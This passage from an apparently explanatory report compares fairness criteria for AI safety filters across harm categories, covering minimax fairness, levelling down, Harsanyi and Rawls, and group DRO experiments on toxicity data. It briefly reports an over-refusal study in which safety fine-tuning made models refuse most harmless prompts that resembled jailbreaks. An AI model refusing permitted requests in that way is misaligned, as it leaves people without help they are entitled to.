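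A developer can set thresholds by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. If the scores are calibrated, a developer who uses one threshold for every group treats a miss as equally bad in each, but the groups will usually have different error rates. To make the error rates equal, the developer must use different thresholds, and so treat a miss as worse in one group than in another.

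Harm categories have the same problem in an extreme form, because harassment is 85 times as common as weapons requests in the traffic of Filters A and B. If Filter B's 1,000 false alarms were split evenly among the three harm categories, 81% of its harassment flags would be correct, but only 5% of its weapons flags would be. To raise the weapons figure to 81% without catching fewer weapons requests, the filter could raise only 4 false weapons alarms instead of 333. So a developer who insists on equal recall for very rare harms has to either accept many false alarms or find a much better detector for those harms.

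### Minimizing the largest error

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) drops the demand for equality. It aims to minimize the highest group error, as group DRO does, and lets the other groups do better if they can. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends this by choosing, among the models that are best for the worst group, those that are best for the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on.

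Suppose a developer can choose among four versions of a self-harm filter, all with the same false positive rate. English speakers send 80% of the self-harm messages, Spanish speakers 15% and Swahili speakers 5%. The table gives the share of these messages that each version misses.

| Version | English | Spanish | Swahili | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 5% | 10% | 40% | 7.5% |
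| Minimax, ties broken by the average | 8% | 25% | 25% | 11.4% |
| Lexicographic | 12% | 15% | 25% | 13.1% |
| Equal error rates | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25.0% |

Swahili speakers do equally well under the last three versions. The lexicographic version has a higher average miss rate but helps Spanish speakers, the second-worst group. The equal-error version helps nobody, and it gives English speakers a miss rate five times their rate under the version with the lowest average.

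The equal-error model is never better for any group than a minimax model chosen from the same set. If every group has an error rate of g in the equal-error model, then its highest group error is also g. The minimax model has the smallest highest group error of any model in the set, so none of its groups has an error above g. If any group has an error below g, the equal-error model has raised that group's error without lowering any other group's. The proof doesn't cover the model with the lowest average error, which is better than any of the others for English speakers.

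The gap can be large in practice. On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex, Diana and colleagues found a minimax model with errors between about 0.295 and 0.325. A standard method for equalizing errors gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the worst-served group did worse than under the minimax model. In principle, a developer could equalize the errors at 0.325 by taking the minimax model and adding random errors for the better-served groups, but the comparison shows what an ordinary equalizing tool may produce. In a second test, on hourly demand for rental bikes in Seoul, the groups were the four seasons, and equalizing only raised the errors for autumn and winter.

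If the only error that counts is the miss rate, the exact minimax problem is trivial, because a filter that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Diana and colleagues therefore cap each group's rate and minimize overall error under the cap, much as a recall floor does. They tested this with false positives on the COMPAS data. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. With the rate capped at 0.05, overall error was 0.39, and lowering the cap to zero raised it to 0.44.

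Tiny measurement errors can completely change which model lexicographic fairness selects, which is a problem for rare harms. In an example from Diana and colleagues, one model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups, and another has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The first is the lexicographic choice because its worst error is lower. But if the developer slightly overestimates the lowest achievable worst error, at 50.1%, the rule also allows using each model half the time, which gives errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. The rule then selects this mixture because its second-worst error is lower, and the third group's error rises from 0% to 25%. The paper offers a more stable definition, but with 20 weapons prompts, recall is uncertain by far more than a tenth of a percentage point, so ranking categories from worst to best would be mostly guesswork.

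### Levelling down

Levelling down means making groups equal by making the better-served group worse off, without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain it with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. The developers can flag more of the black patients whose predictions are uncertain. This catches more cancers but requires extra check-ups, and the developers can continue until further gains would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can still close it by telling some white patients rated high-risk that their risk is low. More white patients then have undiagnosed cancer, and no black patient is better off.

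Fairness software can make results worse for the better-served group because that is how it meets the criterion with the least loss of accuracy. Most tools maximize accuracy subject to equality between groups. Changing the system's least confident decisions loses little accuracy, so the tool changes some in both groups, raising the worse-served group's results and lowering the other's. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-served group would mean overruling confident decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both closed part of the gap by making the better-served group do worse. They concede that these runs can't show whether the loss was necessary. Fairness is usually reported as the size of the gap, and a developer who reads only that figure wouldn't notice the loss.

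Filter A could achieve equal recall in the same way. If its owner switched off detection at random until it caught only 30% of harassment and 30% of self-harm, it would satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, but it would catch 600 harmful prompts instead of 1,845 and no additional weapons requests. Moving from Filter A to Filter B is different because Filter B catches 25 more self-harm and weapons prompts, though it misses 170 more harassment prompts. Whether that whole loss was necessary depends on the technology. If B's developer could restore some harassment recall without extra false alarms or misses elsewhere, refusing to do so for the sake of equality would be levelling down.

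Philosophers use levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, then a world in which everyone is equally badly off is in one way better than a world in which some people do well. Many find this hard to believe, because levelling down benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues connect the objection to the view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. Egalitarians also needn't prefer the levelled-down world overall, since most value welfare as well as equality.

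Levelling down can sometimes help people indirectly. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept it where one group's advantage keeps others from competing for something scarce, such as funding for college sports. They also describe a county in Oregon that temporarily stopped issuing any marriage licences to press the state to let same-sex couples marry. But levelling down can also do harm beyond the material loss. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. White and black residents were then formally equal, but black residents had learned that the city would rather have no pools than share them.

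Catching a threat against one person doesn't by itself leave another unprotected, so recall isn't scarce in the way that college funding is. It becomes scarce when the filter may raise only 1,000 false alarms, or when human reviewers have time for a limited number of flags. Moving some of the false-alarm or review budget from harassment to weapons redistributes recall, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply.

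Another argument for equal error rates is based on incentives. Hardt and colleagues point out that their criteria shift the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. A bank that must lend as accurately to one group as to another loses money until it improves its predictions. The argument is weaker for safety filters, because missed harassment mainly hurts the people harassed. The developer would have a similar incentive only if a customer or regulator penalized it for misses.

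Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates for every group instead of equal rates, which would allow developers to raise the rate for the worst-served group without lowering it for the others. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that enforces such minimums for text, images and tables. The toolkit searches for a threshold for each group and can guarantee that recall is above a chosen level in every group on the data used for tuning. When the group is unknown, a second classifier predicts it. If no set of thresholds meets the requirement, the toolkit returns the closest one. For groups such as speakers of different languages, setting minimum rates seems clearly better than equalizing them. Developers still have to decide how high the minimum should be and how much other groups should give up to meet it.

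### The sum and the worst-off position

The economist John Harsanyi argued that the better of two arrangements is the one with the higher average well-being. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), he treats a society's welfare as a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In one of his arguments, people judge a society as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. A rational person in that position would maximize expected utility, which means maximizing average utility.

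Another argument rests on a theorem. As Mongin (1994) states it, if each person's preferences and those of a moral observer obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. Making the weights equal requires a further premise, such as the assumption that one has an equal chance of being anybody.

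Under Harsanyi's principle, a safety system should minimize expected loss, with errors weighted by severity. The person judging the system might turn out to be the target of a threat, a user in despair, a bystander at an attack or a student whose harmless question the filter blocks. Each counts in proportion to what they stand to lose. Accuracy does not follow this principle because it gives every error the same weight regardless of severity.

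In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls starts from a similar thought experiment but reaches a different answer. People choose the principles for their society's institutions behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, position or talents. Rawls holds that they would follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. For society, this rule becomes the difference principle, which judges institutions by how the least advantaged fare. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off person, Rawls compares them by how the second-worst-off person fares, and lexicographic fairness uses the same procedure.

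Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin is irrational. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however small the risk. Anyone who followed the rule could never cross a street. They would be acting as if the worst outcome were almost certain, even if they never thought in probabilities.

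Harsanyi thought the difference principle had bad moral consequences. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other would gain far more. Similarly, minimizing a filter's miss rate in its worst category would require a change that raised recall from 30% to 31% for one obscure kind of fraud, even if it lowered recall from 95% to 31% for everything else.

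Rawls knew that his principle had such consequences, and defended them by arguing that nobody should be merely a means to other people's benefit. Harsanyi answered that refusing someone a resource because others need it more doesn't use that person as a means, and that always favouring the worst off would wrong everyone else in the same way. Rawls also objected to assigning probabilities without evidence. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that they disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Harsanyi's equal chances express an impersonal point of view, while Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity between people.

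Harsanyi's argument is stronger for most of what a safety system does. Developers can estimate the frequency of most harmful requests from past traffic, and Rawls accepted probabilities that rest on evidence. Rawls's caution fits better where nobody has good evidence, such as for the chance that an answer about pathogens leads to a mass killing. Rawls was also writing about the main institutions of a society and the people who do worst under them. A group with low recall may otherwise be richer and less often attacked than a group with high recall.

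### Priority and sufficiency

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) begins with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, whereas a utilitarian would compare only the size of the benefits.

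Parfit proposed the priority view to explain this judgement. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but equality has no value in itself, so levelling down is not an improvement in any respect. The view can be expressed by adding up the square roots of people's well-being. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then adds as much to the total as raising someone from 25 to 36, so 3 units for the worse-off person count as much as 11 for the other. More sharply curved functions come closer to maximin, and a straight line gives Harsanyi's sum.

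The power mean of category recalls has a similar form, but it gives extra weight to categories with low recall rather than to people who are badly off. A severity weight also differs from priority, because priority also depends on how well off the victim was before the harm. A threat against a homeless teenager might deserve more weight than the same threat against a celebrity with bodyguards, even if it frightened them equally.

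Harry Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency is closest to a recall floor. Writing about money, Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is for everyone to have enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter that some had more. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* explains that "enough" means reasonable contentment and may vary with a person's aims and circumstances. The essay finds serious problems in Frankfurt's own arguments, though sufficiency may still be a useful guide.

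A recall floor resembles the sufficiency doctrine but guarantees less. Someone with enough money actually has it, whereas a floor gives people only an acceptable chance of being protected. With a floor of 0.80, the filter can still miss one harmful prompt in five, and the people hurt by those misses are not sufficiently protected just because the filter caught the rest. What chance is acceptable depends on the harm. A recall of 0.80 may be enough for rude jokes but far too low for death threats. A developer who takes sufficiency seriously would therefore have to consider severity and set different floors for different categories.

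### Harm categories are not people

All four principles compare how people fare, but a harm category is a label that a policy puts on content and has no welfare. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes Harsanyi's premise as ethical individualism, under which moral evaluation depends only on how things are for individuals. Rawls's least advantaged and Parfit's worse off are also people. Low recall for weapons is bad because the weapons might hurt people. If nobody would ever come to harm through a category, its recall wouldn't matter.

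Equal recall across categories doesn't mean that a safety system treats people equally. In much fairness research, the people being classified are also the ones harmed by mistakes, such as a defendant given the wrong risk score. A safety system often classifies one person's message to protect someone else. If it misses harassment, the target suffers, and if it misses a weapons request, the victims may be strangers who have never used the chatbot. For self-harm, the person at risk is usually the sender. False alarms affect people who asked something harmless, and they aren't counted in any category's recall.

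Diana and colleagues note that minimax methods also make sense for "contexts" that aren't groups of people, and they test one on types of internet connection. The aim there is reliable performance when conditions differ, which is sound engineering but gives no moral reason to treat the connections fairly.

Changing the policy's categories can reverse the choice between Filters A and B even when both filters make exactly the same decisions. Suppose the policy merges self-harm and weapons into physical danger, as in the earlier example, and also splits harassment into 1,500 insults and 200 threats. Filter A catches 1,435 of the insults and 180 of the threats, while Filter B catches 1,345 of the insults and 100 of the threats.

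| | Filter A recall | Filter B recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Original policy** | | |
| Harassment | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weapons | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Worst category | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| **Redrawn policy** | | |
| Insults | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Threats | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Physical danger | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Worst category | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Filter B wins under the original policy and Filter A under the redrawn one, although the outcomes are the same for everyone. With a single category for all harm, worst-category recall equals pooled recall. With a separate category for each prompt, it is zero for every filter that misses anything. A developer can get almost any score between these two by choosing the categories. A sum that weights each prompt by severity stays the same however the policy groups the prompts.

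A developer could respond by fixing the categories before testing, which prevents manipulation but doesn't explain why those categories deserve equal protection. If the reason for looking at the worst group is fairness to people, it would be better to measure recall by who gets hurt, for example children, women or speakers of a minority language. The identity groups in Jigsaw's competition come closer to this than a list of topics does.

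### Victims who could object

Some harm categories correspond to identifiable people. Sexual content involving minors harms children, and self-harm instructions endanger people at risk of suicide. These people can object to a filter that trades their safety for a better average. T. M. Scanlon based a moral theory called contractualism on such objections, in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams. Roughly, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The theory compares one person's complaint with another's, so many small complaints don't simply add up to outweigh a large one.

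This is the best case for applying the ethics of the worst off to harm categories, and it changes the comparison between Filters A and B. Suppose, leaving weapons aside, that each harmful prompt affects a different person. For someone at risk of suicide, the chance of a miss is 20% under Filter A and 15% under Filter B, so B lowers it by five percentage points. For someone facing harassment, B raises the chance from 5% to 15%, an increase of ten points. The person at risk of suicide therefore has the stronger complaint if a self-harm miss is more than twice as bad as a harassment miss. Under Harsanyi's sum, the number of people in each position would also matter. With 1,700 people facing harassment and 280 at risk of suicide, B would be better only if a self-harm miss were more than about 12 times as bad.

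The argument supports strong protection for particular people facing grave harm, whether or not their category has the lowest recall, so it doesn't support worst-category recall in general. If a filter's recall were lowest for advice on shoplifting, shop owners would have a complaint, but it could hardly outweigh a child's. The argument is also weaker for weapons, since almost anyone could be a victim and few people can say in advance that the filter leaves them especially exposed.

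People at risk of suicide can also object to false alarms. Many of them come to a chatbot for help, and a filter that blocks every mention of suicide may keep them from getting that help. They might reasonably reject a policy that raised self-harm recall by refusing to talk to them, and prefer one that offered them support or put them in touch with a person.

Comparing complaints one by one also has a drawback. Applied strictly, it would permit leaving any number of harassment victims unprotected to spare one person a slightly larger risk of death. Few people would accept this if there were millions of victims. But if enough lesser harms can outweigh a greater one, the developer again has to set a severity weight by deciding how many are enough.

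## Training experiments that trade average for worst-group performance

The tradeoff between Filters A and B is invented. In real systems, the tradeoff between average and worst-group performance depends on the model, the data and the training method. Researchers measure it by training the same model in different ways and comparing the results. Most researchers have grouped examples by the background of a photo or the identities that a comment mentions, not by kind of harm. In the best-known experiments, accuracy on the worst group rises by 10 to 40 percentage points and average accuracy falls by only a few. The model's scores also become less reliable, which accuracy doesn't measure.

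### The first tests of group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, on three datasets where a misleading cue usually points to the right answer:

- In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos with artificial backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land.
- In CelebA, it must tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men.
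- In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them.

Each combination of a right answer and a cue is a group. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training photos, or 1.2%. Weapons requests make up a similar share, 1%, of the harmful prompts sent to Filters A and B.

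At first, group DRO mostly failed because the team trained large neural networks until they classified almost every training example correctly. This left almost no loss in any group for group DRO to reduce. The errors appeared only on new examples, mostly in the rare groups.

Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, made the method work. One form is a strong penalty on large parameters. Another is stopping training early, here after one pass through the Waterbirds photos instead of 300. The table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on new examples, in percent.

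| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss, full length | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| Group DRO, full length | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Average-loss, stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Early stopping alone greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on the two photo datasets. A model that can't fit every example will get some wrong, and with average-loss training the errors fall on rare examples because those add little to the average. With group DRO, the same limit lowers accuracy on common examples instead. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 26 points higher than with full-length average-loss training, and average accuracy was about four points lower.

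Group DRO can also fail when developers apply it to a model that is already trained. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes classifiers whose losses were often already so low that group DRO barely changed them. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised the share of minority examples classified correctly from almost none to about half, but it lowered the model's confidence and its accuracy on the majority.

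Even with regularization, a model can generalize poorly on small groups. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new photos than on training photos for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. The amount added for a harm category with 100 training examples would be ten times that for one with 10,000. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C was too large, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

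The correction assumes that the training examples, however few, are typical of their group. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, point out that this is often false when data are noisy or change over time. Their method, which they tested on financial data, also alters the training examples within each group to raise the loss as much as possible, with a penalty for large changes. The assumption may also fail for weapons requests, since a few dozen old examples may not resemble next year's.

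### How the algorithm moves weight between groups

Group DRO has to find the worst group while the model is still changing. Sagawa and colleagues do this by updating a set of group weights along with the model:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, take a training example from it and calculate the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
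4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a bigger adjustment the more weight the group has. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the losses for harassment, self-harm and weapons stay at 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70, the miss rates of Filter A. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of how safety filters for image generators treat English dialects, sets η to 0.01. With that value, weapons would have 47% of the weight after 100 updates for each group, and 89% after 500. In real training, the loss for weapons should fall as the model improves on that group, and any group whose loss is then higher starts to gain weight relative to weapons.

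An older version of the algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version shifts the weight gradually and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that the gradual version approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence for them is experimental.

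If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights always leads to the same model as group DRO, so a developer who knew the right severity weights could use ordinary weighted training. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no such weights. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.6 in each of two groups, a second has losses of 0 and 1.0, and a third has losses of 1.0 and 0. Group DRO picks the first. Under any fixed weights that sum to 1, the second or third has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so weighted training never picks the first.

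Sagawa and colleagues also tried fixed weights that make every group count equally. The worst-group accuracy came close to group DRO's on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it was only 64.8%, below both average-loss training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

### Toxic comments and simple reweighting

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied the question in content moderation as part of *WILDS*, a collection of tests for models that face a different mix of data in use than in training. One test, CivilComments, has about 450,000 comments on online articles, adapted from Jigsaw competition data. At least ten people rated each comment for toxicity. The test groups comments by whether they are toxic and which of eight identities they mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. This makes 16 groups, and a comment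 can belong to several.

Worst-group accuracy is then the lowest of eight recalls and eight shares of harmless comments left alone, so it also limits false positives.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighted, toxic and harmless equal | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, toxic and harmless as the two groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |

Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 3,200 more errors on the 133,782 test comments. Neither method in the table used the identities in training. Koh and colleagues also tried separate groups for comments that do and don't mention Black people, but the models weren't significantly better, and the best reached 70.0% worst-group accuracy. Accuracy improved slightly for the Black groups and fell for some others, such as harmless comments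 that mention LGBTQ people. A group DRO model trained with 512 groups, one for each combination of label and identities, did about as well as the other group DRO models.

Much of the gain could come from a change of threshold. Toxic comments make up about 11% of the training data. For a calibrated classifier, giving them the same total weight as harmless comments has roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.11. This amounts to treating a miss as about eight times as bad as a false alarm. A developer whose classifier already gives good scores might get a similar result by lowering the threshold, without retraining. The comparison also differs from the one between Filters A and B, which raise the same number of false alarms, because a lower threshold raises more of them.

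Large differences between groups remained under group DRO. Among comments that mention Black people, the model wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless ones and missed 20% of the toxic ones. Among comments that mention Christians, it wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones and missed 31% of the toxic ones. Some of this may reflect how hard the comments are to judge. Koh and colleagues note that raters may disagree more about some identities than others, and that there were too few examples to check how well a model could do on each group by itself.

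Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods more thoroughly on all four datasets. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and trained each one five times. Their simple methods either sampled every group equally often or discarded data until every group was the size of the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

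| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Groups sampled equally | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The three methods that use group labels differ significantly only on MultiNLI, where group DRO is best. Cutting the groups to equal size was about seven times as fast as group DRO. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives each training example its own weight. It reports better worst-group accuracy than group DRO while using fewer group labels and, on MultiNLI and CivilComments, the best results of the methods it compares.

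The first row of the table is more surprising, because average-loss training reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 60.0% in the original experiment. The wider search for training settings probably explains much of this increase, since Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. For group DRO it dropped by 15 points, more than its lead over average-loss training. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit of group DRO by training several versions of a filter with average loss and using the recall in each category to choose among them.

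Reweighting has drawbacks of its own. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines weights meant to bring the rates of positive predictions in different groups closer together. The weights raised the rate in groups with low base rates and lowered it in groups with high base rates, with the largest drop in small groups. In a safety filter a positive prediction is a flag, so such weights could reduce detection in the small groups where harm is most common.

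### Calibration and deferral

Developers use a classifier's scores to set thresholds and to choose items for human review. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested whether the scores remain usable after group DRO. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 200,000 comments from the CivilComments data, 8% of them toxic, in three ways: with average loss, with weights that favour rare groups, and with group DRO.

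Surana measured calibration error by sorting comments into 15 bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with the share that was truly toxic. An error of 0.10 means the scores are off by ten percentage points on average. The ranking measures come from the Jigsaw competition. A low BPSN AUC means the model scores harmless comments that mention an identity too high, and a low BNSP AUC means it scores toxic comments that mention the identity too low.

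| | Average-loss | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, comments mentioning white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, comments mentioning white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Calibration error, comments mentioning no identity | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |

Both alternatives made the classifier less likely to treat comments mentioning any of the eight identities as toxic, and reweighting had the larger effect for seven of them. But the classifier also became worse at recognizing abuse for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure. Results at a threshold of 0.5 were mixed. After group DRO, the error rate for comments mentioning white people was still about 20 points higher than for comments mentioning no identity, while the gap for comments mentioning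 gay people shrank from 16.5 to 13.7 points.

With average-loss training, the overall calibration error was low, but the error for comments that mention an identity ranged from 0.039 to 0.144. Group DRO removed any significant difference between these comments and those that mention no identity, but mainly by raising the error for the second group from 0.010 to 0.118. Surana's figures imply that the error also rose for seven of the eight identities, for example from 0.039 to 0.125 for comments mentioning women. It fell only for comments mentioning Jewish people, from 0.144 to 0.129, and there were just 83 of those.

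Correcting all the scores with a single temperature, as Hu did, didn't help any of the three models. Reweighting and group DRO also made confident mistakes, scoring 3.8% and 3.3% of harmless comments mentioning white people above 0.99, while average-loss training scored none that high. With either method, a system that automatically removes anything above 0.99 would delete some harmless comments that the original classifier had left for a closer look. Group DRO also raised the score of a harmless remark about how often police shoot white and black people from 0.68 to 0.98.

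With deferral, the classifier decides only when it is confident and leaves the rest to people. This worked well after average-loss training. Deferring the 30% of comments that the classifier was least confident about cut its error rate from 5.35% on all 20,000 test comments (about 1,070 errors) to 0.75% on the remainder (about 105 errors). After group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the classifier deferred more, so reviewers would have spent their time on comments that it mostly got right.

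Even when deferral works on average, it can widen the gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested deferral on five datasets, using models trained to minimize average loss. On MultiNLI, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On CelebA, deferral lowered accuracy in the worst group, because the model was most confident where it was wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, under fairly common conditions on how confidence is distributed, deferral lowers accuracy in any group where the model gets more than half the cases wrong. In Surana's test, deferral never brought the error rate for comments mentioning white people below 14%, whatever the training method.

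Jones and colleagues found that deferral helped every group on models trained with group DRO, including on CivilComments, but Surana found that deferral stopped working. Surana's group DRO may not have worked as intended. To keep training stable, Surana cut the step size η from 0.01 to 0.001, and comments mentioning no identity still ended up with 83% of the group weight. Surana also used only one kind of model, and the confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The safest reading is that group DRO can ruin a classifier's scores but doesn't always. A developer who uses it should recheck calibration and deferral before relying on either.

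### Language-model training and harm categories

Recent work applies similar ideas to large language models, but the groups are rarely kinds of harm. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use group DRO to improve average performance on mathematics problems. They group the problems by how often the model currently solves them, and move problems between groups as it improves. One version gives more weight to groups with high losses. Another lets the model make more attempts at hard problems and fewer at easy ones, keeping the total number of attempts fixed. Each version raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by about 10%, relative to standard training.

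Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply DRO to people's preferences in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from a standard method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. They then minimize the loss under the worst data within a set distance of the training data, which doesn't require dividing the data into groups. They contrast this with an earlier method that has a separate loss for each group's preferences and optimizes for the worst weighting of these losses. Their models did better than standard ones when the test preferences differed from the training preferences.

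Safety researchers have mostly aimed at the worst responses or prompts rather than the worst category. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This reduced harm more than methods that control only average harm, and the model's helpfulness remained competitive. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the harm from the worst prompts when customers fine-tune a model on data that includes harmful examples. Its harm rates were the lowest or close to the lowest of the methods tested.

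Training a model on the hardest harmful prompts can make it refuse many more harmless ones. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on the prompts that most often led them to give harmful answers. The training cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around refusals, from 11.5% on one model and 20.1% on the other to 1–3%. But the models then refused 74–94% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, up from 14–22%. Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts to the training data lowered those refusals to 30–72% but raised jailbreak success by 2 to 6 percentage points.

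No published experiment appears to train a safety system using group DRO with harm categories as the groups. *Not Safe for All* uses group DRO for safety classification, but its 12 groups are based on dialect. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes its rewards as "category-aware", but the only categories are harmful and harmless prompts. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), the groups are the labels the model must assign, which is closer in form to a list of harms. Standard DRO lowered the average group loss in that experiment but also lowered F1 for the main labels by 2.1 points, while a modified version raised F1 by 1.1 points.

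*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) comes closest, because it reports results by harm category. It trains language models to avoid bad outcomes as well as to do well on average, then divides the average of the worst quarter of outcomes by the average of all outcomes. A ratio of 1 would mean that the worst quarter was as good as the rest. On randomly chosen prompts in ten harm categories, ordinary fine-tuning had ratios of 0.07 to 0.36, and the new methods had ratios of 0.60 or more in most categories. The gains were similar across categories, which suggests that training against bad outcomes in general may help weak categories too. But the categories were not used in training, and the ratio measures consistency, not how many harmful requests get through.

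Researchers could run the missing experiment on the CivilComments data, which also have labels for threats, insults, obscenity, sexual content and attacks on identity. Results from Waterbirds may not predict the outcome. The Waterbirds model fails because it relies on the background, and giving more weight to images of waterbirds on land teaches it to use the bird instead. A filter may miss weapons requests for other reasons, such as too few training examples or a lack of the chemistry knowledge needed to recognize them, which extra weight on the same 20 prompts wouldn't supply.

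### What the experimenters choose in advance

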